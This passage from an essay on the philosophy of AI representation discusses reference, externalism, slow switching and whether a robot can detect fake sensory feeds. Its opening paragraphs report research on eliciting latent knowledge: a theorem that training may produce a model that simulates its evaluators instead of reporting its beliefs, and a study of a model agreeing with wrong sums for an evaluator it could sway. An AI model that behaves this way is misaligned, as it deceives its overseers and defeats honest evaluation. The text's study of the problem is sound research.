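In June, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a limit on this kind of training in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Suppose the evaluators' feedback is always correct during training but would be wrong in some other situation. A training method that doesn't favor any one of the models that perform perfectly in training may then produce one that simulates the evaluators instead of one that honestly reports its beliefs, because the two kinds of model behave identically in training. The theorem doesn't show that simulators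 are likely, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine a network's internal states.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that every question clearly refers to something in a language that the developers and the model share. Their theorem is therefore about honesty and takes reference for granted. They acknowledge that it is unclear what an honest answer would be if a question were about something missing from the model's own description of the world. For example, a network might track the contents of every point in the vault without having any state that corresponds to the diamond. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the 2021 work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a person's.

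Alignment Research Center's later proposal, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, is closer to externalism. It suggests finding the normal reason that a diamond appears on camera, then checking whether that reason applies in a new case. If a thief swaps the diamond for an atom-for-atom copy, the picture stays the same, but the normal reason, that a stable object stayed where it was, no longer applies. The same is true of the swapped mug. The check could detect the swap only if the network had information about it.

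Other work from 2026 leaves the problem open. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) proposes a system that must state its assumptions about hidden facts in plain language, but acknowledges that this doesn't fully solve the problem. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a model with descriptions of how easily its evaluator could be swayed, then tested it with the description of a strict evaluator. On average, its rate of agreement with wrong answers to simple sums fell from 48 to 22 percent, though the habit persisted in three of the nine training runs. This case is much easier than the vault because the researchers knew the correct sums.

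### Feeds that respond to action

A system that can move gets more information than a single picture contains. When a robot slides a simple camera sideways, an object's image shifts by fb/Z pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels, b is the distance the camera moves and Z is the distance to the object. If f is 600 and the camera moves 0.1 meters, a mug one meter away shifts by 60 pixels and a wall three meters away shifts by 20. If a stored picture replaces the camera's input, nothing shifts. A network that receives a record of its own commands could learn to detect the mismatch between the commanded movement and the unchanged image.

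In *Engineering Sentience*, Demin, Webb and colleagues (2025) suggest building such checks into AI systems. An extra network would estimate whether a percept is accurate, and could learn to do so by comparing two senses or by checking whether the percept changes as it should when the system moves. They sketch this proposal but don't test it.

A better fake brings back the original limit. Suppose a simulator responds to every command by sending exactly the readings that the real desk would have produced:

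1. The initial readings match, so the robot's internal states and its next command match too.
2. Because the command matches, the simulator sends the same new readings as the real desk would.
3. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

However long the robot explores, its reports will match those of a robot at the real desk. Adding a sense of touch gives the simulator more readings to match, but doesn't change the argument.

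Movement and touch still matter for the distality problem. A robot that can detect a mug from many angles and by touch, and uses the result to pick the mug up, meets more of the proposed conditions for representing mugs than a model that only writes captions. But if the robot detects a fake and outputs "This is a recording," that output doesn't settle what its state was about a moment earlier.

### Slow switching

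If the robot stays connected to the simulator for years, its states may come to refer to something in the simulator. Philosophers call this gradual change slow switching. Block thinks it happens to his traveler on Inverted Earth, where her word "blue" eventually comes to refer to yellow.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skepticism and Content Externalism*, if someone's brain was put in a vat only recently, her word "tree" still refers to trees. For a brain that has always been in a vat, the entry favors one of Putnam's suggestions, that "tree" refers to the program features that cause the brain's tree experiences, because those features play the role that trees play for us.

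It is hard to say when the change would happen in between. Suppose that real mugs caused a model's mug state 900,000 times before someone connected it to the simulator. Different versions of externalism would put the switch at different points:

- **Most common cause in its whole history:** after more than 900,000 simulated mugs.
- **Most common cause among the last 10,000:** after more than 5,000.
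- **Cause during the original training:** never.

Landau and Keren explain that, on Nicholas Shea's theory, a system's states can acquire content as the system learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success. This suggests that a model's states could acquire new content if it keeps learning from the simulator, but might keep their old content if its weights are fixed.

No experiment on the model could settle when the switch happens. Suppose an engineer makes two copies of a model and continues training one on live pictures and the other on pixel-identical fakes, with the same captions in the same order. In the simplest form of training, each step changes the weights as follows:

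Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η∇L(Wₜ; xₜ, yₜ)

Here xₜ is the picture, yₜ is the caption, L is the loss and η is the step size. The copies start with the same weights and receive the same numbers, so every update is the same. Their weights are still identical after a million steps, although an externalist may say that only one of them has states about mugs. If the fake inputs differed from the real ones, the weights could diverge, and an experimenter could measure what each model responded to. But she would still need a theory to decide when a change in what a model responds to is also a change in what its states refer to.

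Slow switching also raises doubts about whether people know what they are thinking. If externalism is true and a person can't rule out being in a vat, perhaps she can't know what contents her thoughts have. One reply is that she can know, without any investigation, that if her word "tree" refers to anything, it refers to trees. A model could likewise output "My word 'mug' refers to mugs." This sentence would be true before and after a switch, because both occurrences of "mug" would change reference together, so an observer can't use it to find out whether a switch has happened.

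### What each position predicts

The table assumes, for the sake of argument, that the model has experiences that match whenever a position allows it. It also assumes that the model is in a mug-related state even when the image is missing. Each cell gives the state's character, content and referent, in that order. "Same" means the same as with the original mug, and "open" means the position doesn't settle the matter. The table treats the recording as a hallucination, but someone who thinks a recording lets a viewer see the original mug would give that mug as the referent.

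| Position | Original mug | Swapped mug | Recording | Missing image | Planted state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loar: experience gives content, the world gives reference | Red-mug look; as of a red mug; the original | Same; same; the replacement | Same; same; nothing | Same; same; nothing | Same; same; nothing |
| Campbell: the object is part of the experience | Includes the original; open; the original | Different; open; the replacement | Different; open; nothing | Different; open; nothing | Different; open; nothing |
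| Schellenberg: content has a place for the object | Red-mug look; includes the original; the original | Same; includes the replacement; the replacement | Same; has a gap; nothing | Same; has a gap; nothing | Same; has a gap; nothing |
| Content from the usual current cause | Open; a red mug; the original | Open; same; the replacement | Open; same, unless recordings become the usual cause; nothing | Open; same; nothing | Open; same; nothing |
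| Content from training history | Open; what training selected the state to track; the original | Open; same; the replacement | Open; same; nothing | Open; same; nothing | Open; same; nothing |
| **An experiment could test** | Whether the state depends on this mug | Which mug the state depends on | Whether the system detects the fake, if the readings differ | Whether there is a mug-related state at all | Whether the report depends on the planted state |
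| **An experiment on the model couldn't settle** | Which link in the chain the state represents | Whether the character or content has changed | Whether the state is about the original mug or nothing | Whether the state has any character | Whether current causes or training history give the state its content |
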